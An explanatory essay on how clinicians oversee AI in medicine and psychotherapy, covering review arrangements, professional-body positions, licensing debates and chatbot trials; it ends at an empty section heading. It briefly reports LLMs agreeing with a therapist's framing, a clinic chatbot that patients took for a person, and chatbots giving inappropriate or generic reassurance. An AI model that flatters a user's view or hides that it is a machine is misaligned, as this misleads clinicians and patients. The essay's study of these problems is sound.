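# Clinician Oversight of AI in Patient Care: AI as the Clinician's Aid and AI That Deals with Patients Directly

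## What separates AI as a clinician's aid from AI that faces the patient?

Doctors, nurses and therapists in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to look up evidence, write notes, draft letters and test a diagnosis. Patients ask the same kind of software about their symptoms and medicines. Some clinics also use AI to deal with patients directly, for example to take a history before a visit or answer messages about prescriptions. Most of these tools run on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that write replies in ordinary language. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the wide interest in LLMs to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

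In the adjunct model, AI informs or assists a clinician, and its output reaches the patient only after the clinician has decided on it. Patient-facing AI exchanges information with the patient directly, with or without a clinician supervising. These are the ends of a range, and a tool's place on it depends on who sees the output first and whether anyone can stop it before it takes effect.

Advice takes effect when the patient reads it and can act on it, and a prescription takes effect when the pharmacy fills it. Prior review means that a clinician examines the specific output before it takes effect. Retrospective review happens afterwards and may cover every case or only a sample.

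Researchers more often sort medical AI by how independently it works. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, the software answers queries and fills in templates, and a clinician confirms every decision. In the middle, it breaks a task into steps and uses other tools, but a clinician reviews the result before any clinical action. At the top, it runs a whole workflow and involves a human only for exceptions, which no current system fully manages. A scale like this can hide whether the AI deals with patients directly. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), for instance, puts software that places draft orders in the medical record on the same level as a system with a component that talks to patients.

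The common assurance of a "human in the loop" is vague, since that person may read every message before it goes out or only a few of them a month later. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing governance frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as systems do more on their own.

### How a language model can be wrong in good prose

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In training, the model processes a large amount of text, trillions of tokens for recent models, and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict the next token. To answer a question, it calculates which tokens are likely to follow the conversation so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A mechanism called attention relates distant parts of the text to one another, so a drug mentioned in the first line of a conversation can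 affect what the model writes in the twentieth.

Developers often train the model further on medical material. Many also connect it to a store of documents so that it can use relevant passages when generating a reply, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

The basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts. Sha and colleagues point out that predicting the next token guarantees neither factual consistency nor valid logic. The same process produces right and wrong doses, so both appear in equally confident prose. Engineers call the false statements hallucinations. Retrieval makes them rarer, but the model can still draw on the wrong document or misstate what the right one says.

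Omissions can do as much harm as falsehoods, and Sha and colleagues single out both omissions and false reassurance. The sentence "Dizziness is a common side effect of blood-pressure tablets and often settles" is true of many patients, and a model is likely to produce something like it. But it is dangerous advice for a man who nearly faints every time he stands up, and a reader who knows nothing about him can't tell that from the wording.

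### One refill request under five arrangements

Suppose this man asks his clinic to renew his blood-pressure tablets and adds at the end that he has been dizzy lately. The dizziness may be trivial, or it may mean that the dose is now too strong for him, that he is dehydrated, or that his heart rhythm is disturbed. The request would be clerical if he hadn't mentioned the dizziness, but now someone has to decide whether to renew the tablets, change the dose, order a blood test or see him today.

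| Arrangement | Who sees the AI's output first | Who can stop it before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The doctor consults AI privately | The doctor | The doctor |
| (b) AI drafts a reply that the doctor sends | The doctor | The doctor |
| (c) AI interviews the patient and a doctor authorises the advice | The patient sees the questions, the doctor sees the advice | The doctor, for the advice; nobody, for the questions, unless a clinician watches live |
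| (d) AI renews the prescription and a doctor audits later | The pharmacy and the patient | No doctor, unless a rule hands the case over first |
| (e) The patient asks a chatbot alone | The patient | The patient |

The patient deals directly with the AI from (c) onwards, but until (d) a clinician still reviews the decision beforehand. A clinician may therefore object to AI dealing with patients but not to the loss of prior review, or may accept AI interviews but refuse to let AI prescribe.

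In arrangement (a), the doctor has read the message and asks an LLM what could explain dizziness in a patient on this drug. The answer may leave out the cause that matters or describe a drug interaction that does not exist. The doctor is the only person well placed to notice, since she has the chart open and has already formed some view of her own. A colleague who reads the record later will see her decision but not what prompted it, unless she wrote that down. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians that grades uses of AI like a traffic light, puts such private brainstorming about a diagnosis in its green zone, where ordinary professional review is enough.

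In arrangement (b), the doctor starts from a finished reply saying that the refill is on its way and to call with any questions. If the draft doesn't mention the dizziness, she has to notice the omission, perhaps at the end of a long queue of messages. Her likely failing is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. The patient may see that the reply ignores his dizziness, but because the doctor's name is at the bottom, he may well conclude that she thought about it and was not worried. This still counts as adjunct use because she decided to send the message, but the value of that decision depends on how she read the draft. The traffic-light guide puts message drafting in its yellow zone and calls for mandatory human review, local validation, audit trails and a way to report errors.

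In arrangement (c) the AI questions the patient before any doctor is involved, asking, for example, when the dizziness started, whether it comes on when he stands and whether he has fallen. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, g-AMIE, which is a version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). g-AMIE may not give individualised medical advice, defined in the paper as a diagnosis or a management recommendation tailored to the patient. A second program checks each reply and can remove any such advice. Once the system has enough information, it ends the conversation, writes a structured clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either releases the message or arranges to speak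 with the patient. This oversight is asynchronous because the clinician reviews the case and authorises any advice after the AI has talked to the patient.

Errors can enter at either stage. If the AI never asks about fainting, the note will not mention it, and the doctor can catch the error only by noticing the omission. The filter may miss a remark by the AI that the symptom sounds harmless, and the patient may act on it before the doctor opens the case. The note can also leave out important information. One that Vedadi and colleagues print from their simulated consultations did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A patient with a dangerous symptom may also be left waiting in a queue unless the system has a rule for escalation, that is, for handing the case to a human clinician when a set condition is met.

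Live supervision narrows some of these gaps. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, let AMIE talk with 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic up to five days before their appointments. Here the AI did tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as matters to raise with their clinician. A physician watched each conversation through a shared screen and had instructions to interrupt on any of four grounds:

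- immediate concern about harm to the patient or others;
- significant distress that the AI had caused;
- potential for clinical harm;
- the patient's own request to stop.

The same physician spoke with the patient straight afterwards and corrected any errors. This is closer supervision than g-AMIE receives, but it occupies a doctor for the length of every conversation, which Vedadi and colleagues designed their arrangement to avoid.

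In arrangement (d), the software checks the request against its criteria, renews the tablets and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. If it missed the dizziness, the patient keeps taking a dose that may be too strong, and he may be the first to discover the error, when he falls. The pharmacist sees a normal prescription and probably not the patient's message. An auditing doctor can record her concordance with the AI (the share of cases in which she agrees with its decision), but she finds this error only if the case is in her sample. By then he has already been taking the tablets, so her audit protects later patients rather than him. An escalation rule that sends every new symptom to a human could have protected him, but only if the software recognised "a bit woozy" as a new symptom. *From Algorithm to Bedside* places autonomous prescribing in its red zone, among the uses to avoid without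 formal evidence and governance.

Patients may not know that they are dealing with a machine. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who exchanged friendly messages about refills and an appointment with "Jennifer" at her clinic. When she arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. A patient who believes that a person has already read about a symptom, such as dizziness, has less reason to mention it again.

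In the last arrangement, (e), the man asks a general chatbot at home. It doesn't have his chart or his latest kidney tests unless he supplies them. It may wrongly reassure him or suggest that he skip his tablets, and suddenly stopping some blood-pressure drugs, such as clonidine, can raise blood pressure sharply. Only he or someone in his family can notice such a mistake. His doctor may never hear of it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 29% of physicians said that no patient had told them about using AI.

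Patients' direct use of AI can also go well. Hugo Campos, first author of *Generative AI as Third Agent*, describes using several chatbots to treat his father's severe rash when the first dermatology appointment was months away. He gave them clinical notes, blood results and photographs, compared their answers, and checked their suggestions through online searches and emails with medical professionals. The rash improved markedly within ten days. This is a single case that he reported himself, and he did most of the checking that a clinician would do in the other arrangements.

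### The supervision medicine already has

Doctors have long been responsible for work that other people do, and the designers of arrangements (c) and (d) borrow from that practice. Supervision of residents, the doctors in specialty training, has the most levels. The UMKC School of Medicine's policy in Kansas City distinguishes three. Under direct supervision, the senior physician is physically present for the key parts of the encounter. Under indirect supervision, she is elsewhere but immediately available. Under "oversight", she reviews the care and gives feedback afterward. First-year residents start under direct supervision.

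Besides listing levels of supervision, residency programmes must show that supervision fits each resident's training and ability and the patient's complexity and acuity, according to the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) requirements reproduced in LSU GME's *VI.A. Patient Safety, Quality Improvement, Supervision, and Accountability*. In guidance, the ACGME (2025), which accredits these programmes, also asks them to explain how they establish that a resident is ready for the next level. Retrospective review of a trainee's work is therefore ordinary in medicine, but only once the trainee has shown they are ready for it.

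State law determines how independently nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe, may work. According to AANP's *State Practice Environment*, full practice rules let them evaluate patients, order and interpret tests, and start and manage treatment, including controlled substances. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* counts 27 such states in 2026, plus Washington, D.C. Other states limit some part of that work or require a formal agreement with another clinician. Oversight can also differ within one clinic. Where Brodeur and colleagues ran their study, an attending physician had to oversee a resident's final plan, while nurse practitioners worked without direct physician oversight.

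Vedadi and colleagues found that even physicians who do supervise have no standard method. In some settings, the physician must co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. The team's g-AMIE design extends co-signing to all individualised advice.

Arrangement (d) most closely resembles a standing protocol, in which a physician approves a written rule in advance and a nurse or pharmacist may then act for any patient who meets its conditions. A refill protocol might allow a nurse to renew blood-pressure tablets if the patient has had a visit within the year, has normal kidney tests and reports no new symptoms. The physician has reviewed the rule but will not see most of the cases. The dizzy man reports a new symptom, so his request goes to a doctor.

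When software replaces the nurse, the rule can stay the same, but some of the protection around it is lost. A nurse who feels uneasy about a message can ask someone, whatever the protocol allows. The levels of supervision used for residents are also easier to copy than the reasons for moving between them. Teachers relax their supervision of a resident after watching the same person for months, but a vendor can replace the model behind a clinic's software between audits.

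### How many clinicians use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% named at least one way they use AI in their practice, compared with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives a better-known figure of 81% for physicians who use AI in their practices. That figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers, and the survey itself labels it "awareness or use". On the stricter count, use has slightly less than doubled since 2023. Even this comparison is loose, because the association has since changed the answer options, lengthened the list of uses and begun to count partial responses.

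The most common use in 2026 was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Thirty per cent used AI for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, 28% for visit documentation and billing codes, and 28% for chart summaries. Nineteen per cent had it draft replies to patients' messages, up from 9%, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Nearly all of these uses fall under arrangements (a) and (b). Patient-facing tools may follow soon. Of the physicians who considered AI health recommendations and self-care tools for patients relevant to their practice, 40% already used them or expected to within the year.

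Unlike survey answers, usage logs do not depend on what physicians remember and choose to report. A study in *JAMA* in October 2026 analysed the logs of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the number of clinicians using the service each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* misstates the 51.9% as a share of physicians, but it also notes that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors.

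Clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. In arrangement (a), the doctor's knowledge is the only check on the answer, yet many of these questions came from doctors working outside the field they know best. The study did not measure what happened to their patients.

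## Where do physicians draw the line, and why?

US physicians are more comfortable using AI themselves than having patients rely on it. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, more than three-quarters believed that AI improves their ability to care for patients, up from 65% in 2023. They tended to support patients asking AI general questions about health and medication, but most were wary of patients using it for tasks that need clinical judgement. Nearly half strongly opposed patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results.

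These physicians generally accept patient-facing AI for questions such as what a blood-pressure drug does. They become wary when the software judges a patient's own case, which comes close to what Vedadi and colleagues call individualised medical advice.

TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* gives a more favorable figure from Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company: 77% of doctors feel positively about their patients' use of AI, though they want patients to tell them about it. "Use" could mean anything from preparing questions to choosing a treatment, so the two surveys may not conflict. These findings concern patients who consult AI on their own, as in arrangement (e), so they are weak evidence of what physicians think about a clinic's own system that interviews patients under supervision or renews their prescriptions.

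Physicians also have reservations about using AI themselves. In the American Medical Association's survey, 40% were equally excited and concerned, and 88% worried about losing skills. Another question found that 88% considered robust proof of safety and efficacy critical to wider adoption.

### The associations' positions

The American Medical Association (AMA) often calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which, according to the AMA, AI should serve as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". Both organizations want AI kept in a supportive role to "ensure maximum benefit and minimum harm to patients" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026).

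The AMA's delegates want legislation to impose conditions on autonomous and semiautonomous AI tools, including those that diagnose or prescribe, but they did not ask for a ban on autonomous AI. Henry lists the conditions in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. Such a tool would need auditable data on its safety and efficacy, and it would have to work with the physician-led team "at the direction of the treating physician". That phrase could mean that a physician approves each prescription, or that she approves a rule in advance, as with a standing protocol. Under the second reading, arrangement (d) might qualify.

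In June, AMA delegates asked the association to study licensing, and in November it took a firmer position on the issue. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives the answer "Not AI", and its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine.

Douglas Spotts, a board member of the American Academy of Family Physicians, told TechTarget that AI can help patients with preparation, education and follow-up questions but should never replace personalised advice from a doctor or another member of the care team. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, held a joint forum with the AMA on accountability for AI. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists the forum's priorities as modernising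 oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce.

The line is harder to keep in practice than to state in a policy. In May the AMA (2026) published five prompts for patients and warned them never to use AI in an emergency or rely on it for decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Yet in the first prompt, the patient describes his symptoms and asks for common causes, how they differ and what details would narrow them down. If the dizzy man from the refill example typed that, he would probably get something close to a doctor's list of possible diagnoses. The AMA wants him to take the list to his doctor, but he decides whether to do so.

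### The argument for the line

AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) gives the profession's reasons at most length. It concedes that the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It reserves to physicians the judgement that fits evidence to one patient's circumstances, accountability for the decision, and the relationship in which patients trust advice. Physicians rarely set their case out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

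1. A sound decision about a patient needs an examination and a full history, and the AI has neither.
2. Someone must be answerable for the decision, and software cannot be.
3. Patients' trust in medical advice rests on a relationship with the person who gives it.
4. A physician should therefore decide before any diagnosis or treatment from an AI reaches the patient.

A clinic could supply much of what is described as missing in premise 1 by connecting the software to its records. The examination is harder to supply, since someone has to measure the dizzy man's blood pressure lying down and standing up. But the doctor who reads his message at her desk hasn't examined him either. She can call him in, and software could do the same if its rules required it. The need for an examination is therefore a reason to see the patient, whether a doctor or software reads the message first.

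In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. The case for a physician is strongest in such emergencies, because chest pain may need an electrocardiogram, blood tests and treatment within minutes. The example is a much weaker argument against letting AI renew a prescription for someone who feels well and had normal tests last month.

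Some information never enters a record. A doctor who has known the man for ten years may remember that he plays down his symptoms. A locum would not know this but is still allowed to treat him. Missing information matters because it leads to wrong decisions, so if an AI with the record proved at least as accurate as doctors on a given kind of case, premise 1 would no longer hold for that kind of case. The proof would have to come from real patients, because they forget symptoms and leave things out, and an actor with a script may not.

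Premise 2 doesn't depend on accuracy, because a patient harmed by a very reliable system still needs someone to explain what happened and put it right. But a person can answer for a decision without reading it beforehand. For example, a physician who signs a refill protocol answers for renewals she never sees. The AMA itself doesn't place all responsibility on the physician. Its November policy would put liability for a defective clinical AI product on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Premise 2 is a good objection to any arrangement in which nobody has agreed to answer for the result, but it doesn't show that a doctor must review each decision first.

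Premise 3 combines a value with a testable prediction, that patients tell more to a doctor they trust and are more likely to follow her advice. Spotts asks his patients what they have heard from AI and from influencers, and his long relationships with them make the subject easier to raise. A patient without a regular doctor gets none of this benefit, so for him the comparison is between AI and a doctor he doesn't know.

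One reason to insist on human clinicians is the belief that being cared for by a person is part of good medicine, whatever the results. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Goel (2026) discusses a federal programme to build autonomous AI agents for cardiovascular disease, and asks whether AI can "protect the soul of medicine" while people who have never sat with his patients decide their fate. His objection rests on a value, so no trial could refute it. But not all patients seem to share that value. In a Bespoke Surgical survey cited by TechTarget, a quarter of patients said they would be comfortable with AI replacing their doctor, though answers about a hypothetical replacement may not predict what people would do when ill. The value supports a patient's right to insist on a human more clearly than it supports a rule that denies patients the choice.

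### Shortage and delay as the real alternative

"A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI" (*JAMA*, April 2026), by Alon Bergman and the physicians Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, starts from the fact that many patients who might use an AI can't see a good doctor this week. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman describes two ways to use AI to address the shortage. The first is to help existing clinicians see more patients. The number of clinicians limits this approach, and higher volumes can worsen burnout. He argues that it cannot close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians. The second is to let software handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision, which he calls the only path that adds capacity.

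A 2026 resolution before the AMA favours AI as the clinician's aid over AI that deals with patients directly. It suggests that AI could analyse large datasets for rural primary care physicians to help them offer care similar to that in cities, though this depends on the area still having a physician.

Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. Before an AI model could practise there, it would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision, as a resident does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. It would receive a licence only after that, valid for one or two years and for a defined scope. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Routine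 cases could end with the AI, which would hand over anything serious or outside its scope.

This answers part of the AMA's case, because the software would have to earn its independence much as a trainee does. The exams are the weakest step, since a model can do well on written questions but badly with a particular clinic's patients. Bergman acknowledges this danger, citing the Epic Sepsis Model as evidence that a vendor's good reports don't guarantee good local performance. He wants every health system to measure outcomes in its own patients.

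The shortage argument also depends on the AI's care being better than waiting, and for some patients it may not be. A man with an irregular heartbeat who cannot get an appointment may go to an emergency department, but if an AI tells him that his dizziness is harmless, he may stay at home. The argument is strongest for minor and stable conditions, where delay does some harm and a mistake is unlikely to be catastrophic. It applies only where doctors are scarce, so a clinic with plenty of them can't use a shortage elsewhere to justify dropping prior review.

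### The claim that AI alone will be better

Emanuel went further in August with three new co-authors: Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* article, they argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, with or without AI, in the cognitive parts of medicine. They say that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks:

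- drawing out the relevant information from patients;
- listing the possible diagnoses;
- choosing tests;
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines;
- managing chronic diseases.

They expect the gap to widen as models improve and as doctors who rely on them lose skill. They write that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some, and perhaps many, workflows by 2030. Wachter, Emanuel's co-author in April, disagrees with them. He supports a licence for autonomous AI, but thinks that the best care will come from physicians with AI and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

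Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that a supervising doctor will make a good AI worse. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a doctor catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers. If the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, she fixes 50 and introduces 9, so her review helps. If it makes one error in 1,000 cases, she fixes half an error on average and introduces about ten. With these rates, review stops paying once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%. More generally, review reduces the number of errors only if

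*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that she spoils.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on the three rates, which vary with the task and can't be worked out from an exam score. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although a doctor who stops one fatal dose and introduces ten harmless errors has helped her patients. A clinic can lower *f* without removing the doctor, for example by requiring a second opinion before she overrules the software.

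Evidence for the five tasks comes largely from simulations. The studies Medical Economics lists include tests of AMIE in simulated exams and of OpenAI's o3 model on complex diagnostic cases. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes widely about medical AI, replied on X that the studies did not reflect real-world medicine and that the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He says a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding back such trials. He also said that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Without that figure, it is hard to say what error rate an AI would have to beat.

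Whyte gave a different reply, telling Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, which is "an art". That doesn't answer Emanuel and his co-authors, whose claim covers five tasks, not the whole of medicine. Epocrates notes in its summary of their article that physical procedures will keep clinicians involved anyway. If software did choose tests better, the art in the rest of the job would be no reason to have a doctor choose them. Whyte would have a stronger argument if he said that the tasks are hard to separate. A patient may mention a symptom only to someone he trusts, and then the quality of the diagnosis depends on the relationship.

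*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a journal article, argues for AI teammates over AI doctors, though it grants that some systems perform impressively, including a chest X-ray screener with 99.9% sensitivity. The Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* cautions more generally that benchmark claims often overstate real-world results.

Both sides have money at stake. Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. Physicians earn their living from work that AI might take over. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would have states declare that regulation must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". Both sides' financial interests are a reason to ask for independent trials, though they don't make either argument wrong.

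### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

Topol has doubts about the August article, but he doesn't defend the AMA's line either. He and Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, have proposed that AI handle some patients from start to finish and doctors handle the others. Tired doctors then wouldn't have to approve long queues of mostly correct AI answers, and they wouldn't change the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Doctors would also have more time for the patients who need them.

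The weak point in dividing cases is the sorting. A clinic could sort by a written rule like the refill protocol, which is easy to inspect, but someone or something must still recognise a vaguely worded symptom. The AI could instead sort by its own confidence, but this fails when it is confidently wrong. A doctor who reviews every case has some chance of noticing the dizziness, but if cases are divided and the sorting goes wrong, she never opens the message. The scheme's safety depends on how rarely that happens, so a trial would have to follow up the patients whom no doctor saw.

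### Objections that evidence could remove

The AMA's own documents allow the line to move. On 13 October 2026 it published a non-binding framework for AI that performs clinical functions. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) quotes the framework's central principle: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Clinicians should first define the function, then ask what shows that the AI can perform it and what happens if it fails. Based on the answers, they should set the AI's authority and the oversight it needs, and revise both as results come in.

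Objections about missing records, poor accuracy and untested safety belong to this kind. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) sets four requirements for unsupervised prescribing. Three are also of this kind: a narrow scope, prospective studies with outcomes at least comparable to established practice, and a system that recognises when a case needs a human. Trials cannot supply the fourth, clear liability, which has to come from legislators and courts.

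The worry about lost skills depends partly on evidence, but more accurate AI wouldn't remove it and might make it worse. Doctors who see only the cases that software refers to them get less practice at ordinary ones. The AMA's August framework calls for the profession to preserve independent expertise so that physicians can still provide oversight. Even Emanuel, who expects AI to surpass doctors at cognitive tasks, told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without it during power cuts and cyberattacks.

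Some objections mix the two kinds. A commentary from Penn LDI on AI prescribing in Utah accepts that refilling stable medicines is less risky than diagnosing disease, but objects to giving AI an authority that has until now required years of education, supervised training, standardised testing and a licence. A good enough test of the software could replace those requirements if they exist only to ensure competence, but not if they also bind doctors to professional duties and expose them to discipline.

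The AMA objects in principle to licensing AI as a physician, since no level of performance would change its position. This objection may matter less than it seems, because the licence Bergman proposes covers a limited scope and need not make the software a physician. The demand that AI work at the direction of the treating physician has larger consequences. A clinic with doctors can easily meet it, but Bergman's rural centre may have no treating physician to direct the AI. In that case, either a doctor elsewhere takes on the role or the patients have neither the AI nor a doctor.

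## Where do therapists draw the line, and why?

In medicine, an AI can take a patient's history and leave the advice to a physician, as g-AMIE does. Psychotherapy can't be separated this way because the conversation is itself the treatment, so a chatbot that talks to a client about her distress is already treating her, even if it never names a disorder or recommends anything.

A woman in treatment for panic attacks might write one evening that she got off the bus again because her heart was racing. Replying "That sounds frightening, and you did the right thing to look after yourself" would be kind, but it would reward the avoidance that keeps her panic going. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) treats panic partly by having people stay in the situations they fear, so a therapist might instead ask what she thought would happen if she stayed on. A filter that screens for diagnoses and drug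 doses would not block the kind reply.

If a therapist had to approve every AI reply before the client saw it, she might as well write the replies herself. She could instead watch the conversation live, read it afterwards, or keep AI out of it. Therapists and legislators disagree about which of these is acceptable. Refilling a psychiatric prescription is different because it is a single decision that a clinician can check. According to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), Utah agreed in March 2026 to let a Legion Health chatbot authorise such refills.

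### What therapists use AI for, and what clients know

Much of what a therapist can do with AI does not involve the client directly. AI can draft her notes after a session and help with case formulation, her working explanation of what causes and sustains a client's difficulties. Trainees can practise on simulated clients before they meet real ones. Clients use the software themselves only when a therapist recommends an app for exercises between sessions.

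The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), a law on AI in psychotherapy, allows AI to prepare therapy notes and to propose a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Accredited training programmes may use simulations if a licensed professional reviews any that involve clinical decisions. Therapists may recommend tools for therapeutic homework if the tools do not diagnose or treat disorders and carry a clear statement that they are no substitute for clinical care.

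Notes are the easiest of these to check because the therapist was in the room. Case formulations are harder to check because the model has only the therapist's account of the client, and LLMs tend to agree with the user. If a therapist describes a client as resistant, the model may produce a fluent explanation of his resistance when the real problem is that the treatment doesn't suit him. A supervisor who listened to a recording of the session might notice that.

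The client may not know that her therapist uses AI. A patient loses little if his doctor looks up a drug interaction without telling him. But a therapy client may have told her therapist things she has told nobody else, and she may feel betrayed to learn that her therapist put her words into software, even if it helped. That loss of trust may lead her to hold back in later sessions, which would harm her treatment.

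Colorado's law closes part of this gap. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must receive written notice of its purpose and consent in writing, and a therapist may not turn away a client who refuses. The consent clause may not cover a therapist who later types what she remembers into a chatbot, because it isn't clear that she has recorded or transcribed anything, though privacy law still applies to her. AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026) describes a fuller duty in Maine, where providers must also explain how they will store, retain and delete session data and whether anyone will train software on it.

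### Who watched the chatbots in the trials

A team at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a generative chatbot for psychotherapy, and trained it on expert-prepared dialogues based on CBT. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They randomly assigned participants to Therabot or a waiting list. They prompted the Therabot group daily for four weeks, then let them use it as they wished for four more.

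Symptoms fell more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% for depressive symptoms, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages describe change among Therabot's users, but the difference from the waiting list is a better measure of what the chatbot contributed. A waiting list is also an easy comparison because people on it receive nothing. The trial can't show whether Therabot works better than a workbook, an older scripted app or a few sessions with a therapist.

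The 95% of participants who tried it sent an average of 260 messages each, over about six hours in total. They rated the therapeutic alliance (the sense of working with someone towards shared goals) about as highly as clients in outpatient care rate it with human therapists.

Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review by Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026). Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. The corrections suggest that participants had already received those replies, in which case staff reviewed every conversation only after the replies were sent.

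If about half of the participants had Therabot, they sent about 26,000 messages in total, and staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. This low rate counts only what staff noticed and thought worth correcting. The researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, but suicidal thoughts still came up. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with the clinicians who read its output, on people at lower risk than many who seek help. Therabot's makers caution that such software can become dangerous to a user in crisis without clinician oversight.

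Olisaeloka and colleagues searched for studies of generative mental health chatbots up to July 2025 and found 21, from 11 countries. Most reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. The exceptions included VCounselor, which trained counsellors watched in real time, and Clare and Emohaa, where human moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content.

Only the studies of Therabot and another chatbot, Woebot, reported a formal process for recording adverse events, so the lack of reported harm from other chatbots is weak evidence that they are safe. The Woebot study recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. HopeBot, which screened people for depression and relied mainly on written instructions to a general model, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance. Commercial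 products seldom appear in journals, so the review may miss safeguards that companies use but do not publish.

The chatbot Limbic Care is closer to ordinary practice. Britain's National Health Service added it to routine group CBT, with clinician supervision and constant monitoring of conversations for harmful replies. It combines OpenAI's GPT-4 with separate modules that interpret what the client writes, detect emotional states and support safety. Clients in group therapy already have a therapist, so the chatbot supplements a treatment that would continue without it.

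Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that clinicians in a large service could read every message the way Therabot's staff did. They suggest using software to pick out risky conversations for a human to review. This may work for suicidal language, which a classifier can learn to recognise. But the software would probably miss the comforting reply about the bus, since nothing in that exchange looks like a crisis.

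### Between sessions, on waiting lists, or not at all

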